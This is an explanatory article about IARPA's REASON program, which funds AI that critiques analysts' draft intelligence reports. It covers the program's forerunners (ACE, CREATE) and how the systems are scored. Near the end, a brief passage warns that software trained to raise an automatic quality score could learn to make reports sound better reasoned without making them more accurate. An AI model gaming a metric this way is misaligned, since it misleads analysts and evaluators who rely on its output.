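# REASON: the US intelligence research program on AI that critiques analysts' draft reports

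## What is REASON, and what problem was it meant to solve?

REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing ONline) is a research program of the US intelligence community. It pays outside teams to build software that reads an analyst's draft report, looks for relevant information the analyst did not use, and comments on where the argument is strong or weak. The program belongs to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the community's research funding agency under the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA announced REASON in late 2022 and opened it to proposals in March 2023.

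### How IARPA works

According to its *About Us* page, IARPA funds high-risk research and then helps the intelligence agencies take over the results. It does not run intelligence operations or deploy tools itself.

Each program starts with one program manager, who serves for three to five years. The manager picks a problem that the agencies face, designs a research program around it and oversees the work to the end. In a recent recruitment notice, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) asks candidates to pitch a program in two pages. They have to explain how people handle the problem now, what is new about their approach, what it would cost, and what its "mid-term and final exams" would be.

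IARPA then publishes a call for proposals, and universities, companies and nonprofits compete for contracts. It often funds several teams, which it calls performers, to get different approaches to the same problem. An independent test team measures how well each performer's system works. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said testing took a fourth of the budget in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). IARPA also expects some programs to fail. In an older description of its methods, it calls failure acceptable as long as the work had technical integrity and the results are on record.

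Steven Rieber, a philosopher by training, was REASON's program manager at its launch. In an interview shortly before the program opened, he told DefenseScoop (*IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel*) that he had taught at a university for some years, then changed careers after the September 11, 2001, attacks to help the intelligence agencies improve their methods. He has never been an analyst, but he developed training courses for analysts in the ODNI unit responsible for analytic integrity and standards. What he saw there shaped REASON.

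### What an analytic report has to do

In an analytic report, an intelligence analyst answers a question for decision-makers, such as whether one country is about to invade another. The analyst seldom has proof. The information is incomplete, some of it conflicts, and some of it may come from people who are lying.

Congress took an interest in how analysts handle this. McMahon (2024) traces the present rules to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which told ODNI to make someone responsible for the objectivity, timeliness and proper method of finished intelligence. The rules themselves are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced a version from 2007. Reports must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources. They must also meet nine analytic tradecraft standards,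 under which an analyst has to:

- describe the quality and credibility of the sources
- explain how uncertain the main judgments are, and why
- keep information apart from assumptions and judgments
- assess alternative explanations
- address what matters to the reader
- argue clearly and logically
- explain any change from earlier judgments
- make accurate judgments
- use visual material where it helps

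Parts of this are very exact. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Analysts may also state their confidence, meaning how solid the basis for a judgment is, but never in the same sentence as the likelihood of an event. The standard on argument is much harder to check. Analysts must support every judgment with relevant information and coherent reasoning, and acknowledge significant contrary information. An analyst can comply in good faith and still leave out a contrary document that their searches missed.

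REASON concentrates on this part of the job. IARPA's call for proposals, in SAM Daily's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON) Program* (2023), defines evidence as information that supports or opposes a judgment, and reasoning as the stated justification for it. Weak reasoning either fails to substantiate the judgment or contains a logical flaw. When bidders asked how a strength could be apparent but not real, IARPA replied that a report can be well written or persuasive without being well reasoned.

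### The Curveball case

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) uses the Iraq war and an informant codenamed Curveball to show what can go wrong.

Starting in early 2000, an Iraqi asylum seeker known as Curveball told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The service passed his account to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's human intelligence branch, but would not give the Americans direct access to him. Defense HUMINT did not try to check whether he was telling the truth. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied mainly on Curveball for their claims about the mobile plants. Secretary of State Colin Powell drew on the same sources when he spoke to the United Nations in February 2003. Investigators found no such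 plants after the invasion, and in May 2004 the CIA formally declared Curveball's reporting a fabrication.

A presidential commission's 2005 report on the failure found that there had been early warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his account, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. Images of a site Curveball had described also showed a wall across the path he said the trailers took. Analysts "set that information aside" and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool US intelligence. Nobody told Powell about the doubts about Curveball.

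The case only partly supports the argument for REASON. The commission blamed poor vetting of the source, poor communication with policymakers and poor leadership, as well as analysts who believed what suited their theories. Software that comments on drafts could help with the analysts' reasoning but would do little about the other failures. The analysts also already knew about the wall and had explained it away, so a tool that only retrieved missing evidence would have shown them something they had already dismissed. A comment on their reasoning might have helped more, for instance by pointing out that Iraqi deception could explain away almost any image.

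A less famous part of the same episode is a better example of where the program could help. Another informant, with ties to the exile group the Iraqi National Congress, had also reported mobile laboratories. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report. By July analysts were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate. If the software had access to the notice, a search for contrary evidence might have shown it to the drafters. Without that access, the software might have recommended the fabricated report as additional support.

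### Structured analytic techniques

Intelligence agencies already had step-by-step procedures, called structured analytic techniques, that were meant to reduce this kind of error. One of the most prominent is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer formulated. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. Only inconsistencies count toward the score, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. This is supposed to stop the analyst from simply collecting support for a favorite explanation.

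Here is how a small table for Curveball could have looked. The ratings are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | The mobile plants exist | Curveball made them up |
|---|---|---|
| He describes the plants in technical detail | consistent | neutral |
| Images show a wall across the trailers' path | very inconsistent (−2) | consistent |
| Another informant reports transportable plants | consistent | inconsistent (−1) |
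| **Total inconsistency** | **−2** | **−1** |

Fabrication comes out slightly ahead. But an analyst who suspects that the wall is a decoy will rate it as neutral, which removes the −2 and makes the plants the better explanation. The table helps a reviewer by showing the analyst's judgments, but the answer still depends on those judgments.

Experiments on whether the technique helps in practice have been discouraging. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian university graduates six invented police cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Much as in real work, the evidence came in vague terms such as "likely" and from informants of varying reliability. Some participants used the technique, with software made for it, and the others worked however they liked. The researchers then checked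 whether each person's probabilities were coherent. For example, the chances of "gang member" and "street artist" should add up to 100 percent. Participants who used the technique did no better on any of the tests, and they tended to treat evidence that favored neither explanation as if it favored one.

These participants were not analysts, and the experiment measured coherence, not accuracy. Karvetski and Mandel review earlier work that partly addresses these limitations. In one experiment, intelligence analysts told to use the technique gave less coherent and marginally less accurate probabilities than colleagues who used no technique. That task presented evidence as exact percentages, which analysts rarely get. Whitesmith (2019) found that the technique did not reduce confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or using evidence to support a preferred view. Mandel was involved in most of the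 other experiments, so the findings are not fully independent of one another. Still, they are consistently unfavorable to the technique, and they cast doubt on the common assumption that structured techniques are harmless at worst. They concern only one technique, and others may do better.

IARPA gives a different reason for wanting something new. In its call for proposals, it says that many structured techniques take a lot of additional time and "are therefore not widely used". Analysts had also told Rieber that the techniques and the training took too much effort for busy people, and he went to IARPA to look for methods that required much less.

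But automating structured techniques saves time without making them more effective. A computer could fill in a table of competing hypotheses in seconds, and the table would be no more valid than one filled in by hand. IARPA seems to allow for this, since its call says some comments might come from automating "effective" structured techniques, together with other innovations. IARPA leaves the performers to work out which techniques are effective.

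### Comments on demand

IARPA proposed software that comments on an analyst's draft at the press of a button. The analyst writes the draft in the usual way, and the comments suggest further evidence for or against its judgments and identify strengths and weaknesses in its reasoning. The analyst uses the comments that seem valuable and ignores the others. IARPA told bidders that the cycle could repeat, with new comments after each revision. IARPA's program page, *REASON*, compares the software to an automated grammar checker, but for evidence and reasoning.

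The comparison describes how the tool should feel to use better than it describes the technical problem. Rieber pointed out to DefenseScoop that real-life reasoning about complex issues lacks the formal rules of grammar and spelling. A grammar checker can flag a singular verb after a plural subject without any knowledge of the topic, but judging whether a troop movement supports a forecast of invasion requires some understanding of what armies do and why.

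Rieber described what he called a stylized hypothetical. An analyst has finished a draft and thinks it covers everything necessary. REASON points to a report that the analyst had not recognized as relevant and that contains evidence against the draft's main claim. The analyst reads the report and lowers the confidence level of the judgment. The conclusion can stay the same, but the decision-maker gets a more accurate idea of how well the evidence supports it.

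Whether this is an improvement depends on the quality of the new evidence. If that evidence came from an unreliable informant, the analyst's original conclusion may have been right. In IARPA's design, the analyst still has to judge the source.

IARPA set limits on the program from the beginning. Its November 2022 fact sheet, also titled *REASON*, rules out replacing analysts, writing complete reports and adding to analysts' workload. Rieber defended the limit on writing reports, saying that software that did this would have to be "just about perfect" because an error could go straight into a national security decision. If the software only offers comments, a human expert can throw out the bad ones.

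This is a good argument so long as analysts can tell which comments are bad. An obviously wrong comment wastes a few seconds, but a plausible wrong one could weaken a sound report, and the hurried analysts REASON is meant for have the least time to check it. Human review lowers the standard that the software has to meet, but experiments with people using it are needed to find out by how much.

Rieber also thought that good automated reports were "still a long way off", because writing software made glaring errors and could not compete with people who had studied a subject for years. That assessment of the technology around the start of 2023 has dated quickly. His argument about the consequences of mistakes has held up better, since it applies to any system that still makes them.

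### The timetable

On December 14, 2022, IARPA published *REASON Proposers' Day* (2022), an invitation to a briefing for potential bidders. The briefing took place on January 11, 2023. The call for proposals followed on March 20, with a deadline of May 8. The plan was for three and a half years of work, with a 24-month phase followed immediately by an 18-month one. IARPA said at the outset that there was "no guarantee of success", but Rieber thought AI had advanced far enough to give the program a very good chance.

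## Which earlier IARPA programs led to REASON, and how does it differ from them?

By the time REASON opened, IARPA had been funding research on improving analysts' judgment for more than a decade, most of it on forecasting. The closest forerunner to REASON was CREATE, which Rieber also managed and which tried to improve the reasoning in analytic reports. The teams behind CREATE's tools got good results in their own experiments, but IARPA's independent test collapsed because too many volunteers quit.

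### ACE and the Good Judgment Project

The Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE) ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 to find better ways to collect and combine many people's forecasts. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists five lead contractors, including George Mason University and the University of California, Berkeley. According to a government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the teams recruited thousands of people, who answered about 100 questions a year on political, economic and social events. One question, cited in *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, was whether the president of Tunisia would flee into exile within six months. Every day the teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened.

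The evaluator used the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. ACE used a version that sums the squared differences over all possible outcomes. If the event happens, the 0.2 probability given to "does not happen" adds (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for a total of 0.08.

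Forecasters get the best Brier scores by stating what they really believe. If many events each have an 80 percent chance of happening, forecasting 0.8 every time gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to certainty worsens the average to 0.20, and forecasting 0.5 worsens it to 0.25. The method needs many questions because even a perfectly judged 0.8 scores badly one time in five, so a single score means little.

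After two years the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was far ahead of the other teams. It beat the benchmark, the plain average of a comparison group's forecasts, by about 70 percent, while IARPA's goal had been 50 percent. The case study credits several methods. A one-hour online course made individual forecasters about 10 percent more accurate. The team also gave more weight to forecasters with good records, then pushed some combined forecasts toward certainty, for instance from 70 to 90 percent.

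That last step is risky because moving from 0.7 to 0.9 improves the basic Brier score by 0.08 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 if it does not. It therefore improves the score on average only if such events happen more than 80 percent of the time, which the researchers could check because they had the outcomes. The case study lists Rieber as the contact for ACE, so he was already familiar with this kind of testing when he started REASON.

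### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The next forecasting program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), combined human and machine forecasts. Its program manager, Seth Goldstein, said in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* that it would combine ACE's crowds with the automated models of another program, Open Source Indicators.

*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that a University of Southern California team built for IARPA's HFC program. Users chose questions on topics such as oil prices or battle deaths. Some saw only historical data, while others also saw a statistical forecast, which they were free to ignore. The software then combined the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to sources that had done well. In an eight-month trial with 1,085 users and 398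 questions, the hybrid system was more accurate than a baseline with no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters also did better when they could see the machine's forecast than with the data alone. IARPA's *HFC* reports a 10 percent gain for the program over the human-only baseline.

About 45 percent of the questions matched a single series of numbers, such as a country's interest rate, that the software could extend into the future. For the others, the team's models either covered very few questions or performed poorly. HFC therefore did little to show that software could follow an argument in prose, as REASON requires.

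### CREATE

Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE) began in January 2017. In ODNI's *To Improve Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing* (2017), Rieber said that ACE had used crowds to make accurate forecasts and that CREATE would combine crowds with structured techniques to improve reasoning. CREATE's tools would also help analysts explain why they rejected plausible alternatives and what they still did not know.

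Four universities led teams, each with its own system:

- George Mason built Co-Arg, in which users break a hypothesis into smaller claims and connect these to evidence.
- Monash built BARD, in which groups draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities that the software updates as evidence comes in.
- Syracuse built TRACE, a web application that offers a flexible set of reasoning techniques.
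- Melbourne built SWARM, a platform where groups draft and criticize analyses together.

Parts of the Syracuse plan look a lot like REASON. The business journal CNYBJ reported that the team had an $11.5 million contract and planned to use language processing to detect reasoning errors, with prompts to guide users as they worked. But Co-Arg's workings are the easiest to follow in detail.

### How Co-Arg worked

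*Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) explains the procedure with an invented case about what happened to a canister of radioactive cesium-137 missing from a company.

Each member of the team first reads the case alone. The developers added this step after some test users complained that whoever started first framed the problem for everyone else. The members then propose answers in a web tool, Argupedia. In the example, the first member suggests that the canister was stolen, misplaced or lost. The second rewords the first two answers, rejects "lost" and adds that someone at the company may be using the canister without having checked it out. The members vote, and the software deletes any wording that nobody supports.

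Next, the team sketches an argument for each answer. For theft, the argument is that a truck came in, someone loaded the canister from its locker, and the truck left. Members attach evidence for and against each argument and rate the credibility of each item. If three members rate an item "barely likely", "likely" and "more than likely" to be true, the team's rating is "likely".

From then on, everyone works alone in a second tool, Cogent. The user splits each answer into simpler claims until the evidence bears on them directly, and the software calculates the probabilities from the bottom up. For each piece of evidence, it takes the lower of two ratings, credibility and relevance. In the training course, a source with a good record reports that an apocalyptic sect has a member with a chemistry degree. The report is very likely to be true, but a degree makes it only "likely" that the sect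 has the expertise for chemical weapons, so the result is "likely".

If a claim needs several things to be true at once, Cogent uses the probability of the least likely one. This is simple, but it can greatly overestimate the claim's probability. Suppose the sect needs expertise, materials and money, and has an independent 70 percent chance of having each. Its chance of having all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, but Cogent's rule gives 70 percent. The rule is correct only if a sect that has the hardest one to get always has the others. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2019) defends the approach on the grounds that no single theory of probability handles every defect of real evidence, such as ambiguity and gaps. Even if that is true, the rule still gives the wrong answer when the conditions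 are independent.

Before writing the report, the user runs a check for mistakes and signs of bias. If the theft hypothesis has only arguments in its favor, and each of these has only supporting evidence, the software warns that the user may be biased toward confirming it. It also checks for signs that the user settled for the first answer that seemed good enough. The software then generates a structured report, which the user edits for readability.

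### What the tests of CREATE found

IARPA wanted an independent comparison of all four systems. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and the company Good Judgment Inc. planned to have thousands of volunteers solve problems with the systems, while others used ordinary Google documents. According to *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), a paper by the Monash team, the volunteers got no significant pay, and so many left, whichever system they used, that the testers stopped early without any statistically useful data.

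The Monash team had expected this and ran its own trial with 256 paid participants. Some worked in teams of six to nine with BARD. The others worked alone with Google's tools, a guide to good reasoning and some training in calculating probabilities by hand. Over five weeks they worked on three problems that contained known traps. One trap was "explaining away". A wet lawn makes both rain and a sprinkler more likely, but once you learn that it rained, the probability that the sprinkler was on should return to its original value. People often fail to adjust it properly.

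Markers scored the reports without knowing which group had written them, giving points for correct answers and for specific observations that supported them. BARD teams averaged 41 percent of the available points, compared with 17 percent for the individuals. The gap ranged from 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores, depending on the problem. IARPA's targets for the program, on a similar scale, were 0.25 in the first phase and 1.0 in the last.

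The trial has two important weaknesses. It compared teams with individuals, so part of the gain may come from teamwork. In an earlier experiment where everyone worked alone, BARD's advantage was smaller but still substantial, at 0.8 standard deviations. The problems also suited BARD very well because they supplied the exact probabilities that a Bayesian network needs, which analysts almost never have.

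Melbourne's test is more relevant to real intelligence work because it used professional analysts. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) compared reports by groups on SWARM with reports by analysts using their organizations' normal methods. The SWARM reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher on quality of reasoning. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average SWARM report would score higher than about 91 percent of the others. In Syracuse's online experiment, people with college degrees reasoned better with the flexible TRACE system than with a fixed sequence of steps or no technique at all.

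These findings are much more encouraging than those from experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the CREATE systems used different techniques, often combined with group work. But each positive result comes from the team that built the system being tested, and the only trial that could have tested them all produced no answer.

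IARPA planned CREATE to last four and a half years, but according to IARPA's *CREATE*, it ended in February 2020 after about three. The page doesn't explain why. It describes one practical use, in which roughly 100 Australian researchers spent three weeks using SWARM to analyze ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. Their report went to the health minister in April 2020.

### FOCUS

Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS) dealt with claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Most lessons that agencies draw from their failures depend on such claims. For example, a reviewer may conclude that analysts would have avoided an intelligence failure by double-checking their assumptions. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, Jeff Alstott was the program manager, and there was little research on whether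 such lessons are usually right.

Nobody can rerun history with one decision changed, so IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, where researchers can make such a change and see what follows. IARPA's summary of the program gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to tell how well any of the methods worked.

### How REASON differs

IARPA officials linked some of these programs themselves. Goldstein linked HFC to ACE, and Rieber linked CREATE to ACE. The link from CREATE to REASON is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because Rieber managed both programs, both concern the quality of argument in analytic reports, and REASON avoids the problem that ruined CREATE's main test. There is less reason to think that FOCUS influenced REASON, though both programs share an interest in testing analysts' methods by experiment.

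That problem was the effort CREATE's systems required. An advertisement for CREATE's study on Science Near Me asked volunteers for two to three hours a week. In IARPA's trial, more people dropped out during training when the training was longer, and Monash lost up to half of its participants per week in pilot studies before it changed the design. These volunteers were unpaid or paid little, and analysts might have been more persistent. Still, analysts had already told Rieber that structured techniques took too long. REASON is meant to provide comments "with no additional effort from analysts", according to its call for proposals, which HSToday excerpted.

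This makes the job much harder for the software. Co-Arg can detect one-sided evidence by little more than counting, because the user has already entered every claim and marked each item of evidence as for or against it. A REASON system must identify the claims in ordinary prose and determine which sentences support them. If it misreads the argument, its comments will address an argument the analyst never made. The analyst also loses whatever benefit comes from building the structure by hand, such as noticing that a key claim has no evidence.

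The other big difference is how IARPA measures success. It could score forecasts from ACE and HFC against what happened, but it has no such measure for most arguments, so people have to judge how good they are.

### Does REASON apply more broadly?

IARPA argues in the call for proposals that REASON will apply more broadly than its forecasting research, because every analytic report contains evidence and reasoning. It is right about the scope, since many intelligence questions are not about the future. Co-Arg's practice problems included which missile system one country was selling to another and why a finance minister had resigned. A forecasting tournament does not help an analyst answer questions like these, and a policymaker cannot learn from a forecast alone, even a good one, why it is likely to be true. Rieber made a similar point about CREATE in Route Fifty's *Building machine parts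 for intelligence analysts* (2017), where he described thinking through hypotheses and contrary evidence as what analysts do for a living.

But a tool that applies to every report may not improve them, and improvement is harder to show without a ground truth, meaning a known correct answer. Forecasting systems can be tested against one. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test in which AI agents forecast 1,907 questions whose outcomes are already known, using a frozen copy of the internet so that they cannot look up the answers. Developers get an exact score right away without reading the agents' explanations, so they can try many versions of a system and keep the best one.

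Human ratings of arguments are a much weaker guide to accuracy. For the SWARM project, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues collected 279 written arguments from teams that had worked on 17 problems with known answers (*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, 2023). Raters saw two arguments about the same problem and chose the better justified one. When one team's answer was more accurate than the other's, novices chose that team's argument 62.2 percent of the time and experts in reasoning chose it 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

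Good reasoning and correct answers tend to go together, and experts can partly see it. But the experts still preferred the argument for the less accurate answer about one time in four. Real reports are probably harder to judge. Most of the problems came with all the information needed to solve them, and raters could sometimes work out the answer independently, which they can't do for a report on a foreign leader's intentions.

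The lack of a ground truth also removes a safeguard against bad measures. Marcoci and colleagues found that a statistical model could predict the accuracy of arguments quite well from linguistic features of the text alone. This would make automatic scoring easy, but the people who wrote those arguments were trying to solve the problems, not to raise a score. If developers trained software to raise such a score, it could learn to make reports sound better reasoned without making their conclusions more accurate. In a forecasting tournament, comparing the forecasts with actual events would soon reveal this.

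Forecasting scores cover only questions that events will clearly settle, and a forecaster can be right for bad reasons. An analyst explaining why a minister resigned, for example, needs help that a Brier score cannot evaluate. IARPA's case for REASON is therefore reasonable, but by covering a wider range of analysis, the program gives up the clearest evidence that IARPA's earlier programs could offer.

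## How are the systems supposed to work, and how are they tested?

IARPA divides the work of a REASON system into three task areas: finding evidence, judging reasoning and writing comments. IARPA's test team scores each area. Each phase also has a final exam, in which people write reports and raters score the results.

Most of the public detail dates from April 2023, when IARPA answered 168 questions from prospective bidders. Many were about page limits and forms, but dozens were about the tests, and some bidders were openly skeptical. IARPA often replied that the details would be in a test plan for the winning teams. It has not published that plan.

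### One draft report, three tasks

In an invented example, an analyst's draft says that Country A is unlikely to invade Country B this year, because A's leader has promised not to and A's troops near the border are only there for a yearly exercise.

For the first task, the system searches a fixed collection of documents, the corpus, for evidence that the draft does not cite. It returns up to eight passages for the whole report, best first. The top passage might come from a news article about A's army moving field hospitals to the border. The system does not have to explain its choices at this point. If there is nothing new to find, it should report that.

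For the second task, the system lists up to eight strengths and weaknesses in total. One strength might be that the draft gives the dates of earlier exercises, which supports the claim that they are routine. A weakness might be that the draft takes the leader's promise at face value.

In the third task, the systems turn this material into comments. For example, a system could point out that the leader made the same promise before an earlier invasion, cite the article that reports it, and suggest that the analyst explain why the promise deserves more trust this time. The comments appear in a word processor, probably Microsoft Word, and the analyst can ask for them in batches. Comments may include images, although the systems only have to analyze text.

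Several bidders wanted the software to adapt to its user, for example by tracking which comments an analyst accepts. IARPA told them not to expect enough interaction with any one person for that, because only the final exams involve human users. A beginner and a veteran who submitted the same draft would probably get similar comments.

Another bidder's system could describe evidence that is not in the corpus but would strengthen or weaken a claim if found. The bidder argued that this would help agencies decide what information to request. IARPA replied that answers to the test problems may cite only items in the corpus. This makes scoring easier, because raters can check each answer against the passage it cites. It also means that the evidence test excludes useful advice about what to look for outside the corpus. For the invasion draft, for example, the best suggestion might be to find out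 whether the field hospitals have received blood supplies.

### The corpus and the test problems

IARPA promised bidders a corpus with at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets. It did not plan to remove irrelevant sections such as sports. The corpus also contains analytic reports. Most are public documents that resemble intelligence reports, but some may be declassified intelligence reports. Regular updates keep the corpus current. Performers may also train their systems on other data.

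A news archive is a good test of whether software can find a relevant passage among a huge number of irrelevant ones, but it is less useful for testing how software handles bad sources. Reputable newspapers try to check their stories, while an intelligence agency's files can include reports from fabricators such as Curveball. IARPA said that judging a source's reliability might be part of the second and third tasks, but left the details for later.

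In each evaluation cycle, the test team gives every system the same new set of about 25 challenge problems per task area. Topics include military, political and environmental questions. Before the first cycle of each kind, performers get five practice problems, each with a sample solution that the test team has marked.

Twenty-five problems are enough to reveal large differences between systems but not small ones. If a system's scores typically vary by 0.2 from problem to problem, the margin of error on its average is about 0.08. Testing every system on the same problems helps, because a hard problem tends to lower all their scores.

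### Scoring the evidence

IARPA scores the first task with a measure it calls anDCG. The name and IARPA's description match a measure for search engines that *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) introduced. Older measures judged each search result in isolation, so a list of near-copies of one good page could get a high score. The 2008 measure gives less credit for each repeat.

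The test team first searches the corpus by hand for evidence missing from the draft. After the systems return their lists, the team checks whether each item repeats evidence already in the draft, how relevant it is and which category it belongs to. Performers never see the categories, which for a report about an invasion might include troop movements, leaders' public statements and similar past cases.

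This example is illustrative, because IARPA left the exact formula to the test plan. Suppose a system returns three equally relevant passages for the invasion draft. The first two both cover military movements, so the second counts half as much as the first. Each passage's value is also divided by log₂(rank + 1), because a reader is less likely to reach lower items.

| Rank | Passage | Type | Value | Divided by | Points |
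|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Field hospitals move to the border | A (movements) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Fuel trucks move to the border | A (movements) | 0.5 | 1.585 | 0.32 |
| 3 | The leader broke a similar promise before | B (past cases) | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| | **Total** | | | | **1.82** |

An ideal list would have three items of different types, for instance by including a minister's threat against Country B (type C, public statements), and would score 1 + 1/1.585 + 1/2 = 2.13. The system's result is its total divided by the ideal total, or 1.82/2.13 = 0.85. If it had put the broken promise second and the fuel trucks third, its result would have been 0.88. This fits IARPA's statement to bidders that if two lists are equally relevant, the one with less redundancy among the first few items scores higher.

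Giving repeats half credit is common. Clarke and colleagues do it in their worked example, and so does *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) in its tests of search systems for AI agents. The choice can change which method looks best. Clarke and colleagues ran 75 queries on a newspaper collection with a standard search method, then added a step that assumes the top results are relevant and uses them to improve the query. The added step produced the usual gains when repeats got full credit, but none when they got half.

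It is less clear whether a discount on repeats suits intelligence work. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that repetition can be useful because it may make a reader more confident that the information is correct. An analyst might well prefer a second, independent report of troop movements to a loose comparison with some earlier war. IARPA said that relevance comes first and redundancy only lowers an item's value, but without the formula it is impossible to know which of these two items would be valued more.

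One of the bidders' two main objections to the measure was that relevance is subjective. A bidder pointed out that historical analogies are often just opinion and asked for a theoretical definition of good evidence. IARPA replied that the people who design and rate the problems would judge relevance, and that they may take the quality of evidence into account. Another bidder asked whether several people would judge each item independently. IARPA again referred to the test plan, so the answer is not public. The answer matters because people judge relevance inconsistently, as Clarke and colleagues note.

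The other objection was that the test team cannot know the ideal list, since nobody can read 25 years of news for each problem. IARPA's solution is to build the ideal list from the best items that the test team or any of the systems found. This is a sensible way to catch things the test team missed, but it makes a system's score depend on what the other systems find. If nobody had found a passage of type C in the example, the ideal list would have been A, B, A, with a total of 1.88, and the same three passages would have scored 0.97 instead of 0.85. A perfect score therefore means that nobody found anything better, and the corpus could still contain important evidence.

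### Scoring the reasoning

Judging from a bidder's question about the call for proposals, the test team scores the second task with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's points that are valid. Recall is the share of the points on a reference list that the system found. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high.

Suppose the reference list for the invasion draft has ten strengths and weaknesses, and a system returns eight points, five of which are on the list. Precision is 5/8 = 0.625 and recall is 5/10 = 0.5, so F1 is 2 × 0.625 × 0.5 / 1.125 = 0.56. A system that got all eight right would score only 0.89, because it can return at most eight of the ten.

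A bidder objected that nobody can list every strength and weakness in a report. The test team may plant some flaws in a draft, but the draft will inevitably have many more. IARPA promised not to penalize systems for valid points that are not on its list.

That is fair, but it gives the raters a lot of influence. If they accept two of the three extra points in the example and add them to the list, seven of the system's eight points are valid, and it has found seven of the twelve points on the list. Those two judgment calls raise its F1 from 0.56 to 0.70.

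Another bidder asked whether it would be better to return only weaknesses, since an analyst needs to hear less about strengths. IARPA answered that the score does not distinguish between the two, and that deciding what to tell the analyst first is part of the third task. In its usual form, F1 also counts every point equally. A system could therefore score well by listing the strengths of a competent draft while missing the one flaw that undermines its conclusion.

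### Rating explanations and comments

A system can spot a real flaw but describe it so badly that the analyst can't use the advice. The call for proposals therefore includes two ratings, Reasoning Explanation Quality for the second task and Reasoning Comment Quality for the third. According to one bidder, the call listed the criteria for comments as correct, appropriate and clear in one place, and as actionable, understandable and useful in another. These requirements differ, since a comment such as "The leader has broken a promise before" is correct and clear but doesn't tell the analyst what to do. IARPA did not explain to the bidder how the two sets of criteria were related.

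IARPA planned to define both ratings only after it had chosen the winning bidders, yet its call for proposals required a firm theoretical basis for each bidder's strategy to meet the program's metrics. Bidders complained that they could not confidently propose a credible approach without knowing the measure, and asked for a later deadline, but IARPA refused. The delay in defining the ratings probably harmed the proposals more than the research, since the winners would get the test plan at the kickoff meeting or soon after.

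IARPA had been looking for ways to measure reasoning well before this. In November 2021, it issued a request for information, *Methods for Evaluating Analytic Quality of Reasoning RFI*, with Rieber as the contact. It asked how to tell whether a report addresses all the key evidence, evaluates it properly and draws accurate conclusions from it. IARPA wanted measures for real-life issues where the correct answer may never be known, and was less interested in artificial problems that come with all the information. It preferred objective measures, but if a method relied on experts, it wanted to know how well they agreed with one another, how much training they needed and how long they took to rate a report.

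It also asked how each method distinguished good reasoning from good writing. When a bidder asked in 2023 for an objective way to tell the two apart, IARPA did not give one. This is a serious problem when testing software that writes fluently, because a smooth, confident comment can seem more insightful than it is and lead raters to favor the wrong system.

### The final exam

The first two tests measure whether the software finds the right things, and the comment ratings measure whether its advice looks good, but none of these shows that an analyst will write a better report with it. In the final exam, individuals write reports, and raters give each one a Report Quality Score, which covers six of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy.

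Accuracy is the only criterion that requires raters to know the correct answers. They can check whether a report considers alternatives, for example, just by reading it. In 2021 IARPA wanted measures that work without correct answers. It did not explain to bidders how raters would score accuracy. Questions with known answers would solve the problem, provided the participants don't already know the answers and can't look them up.

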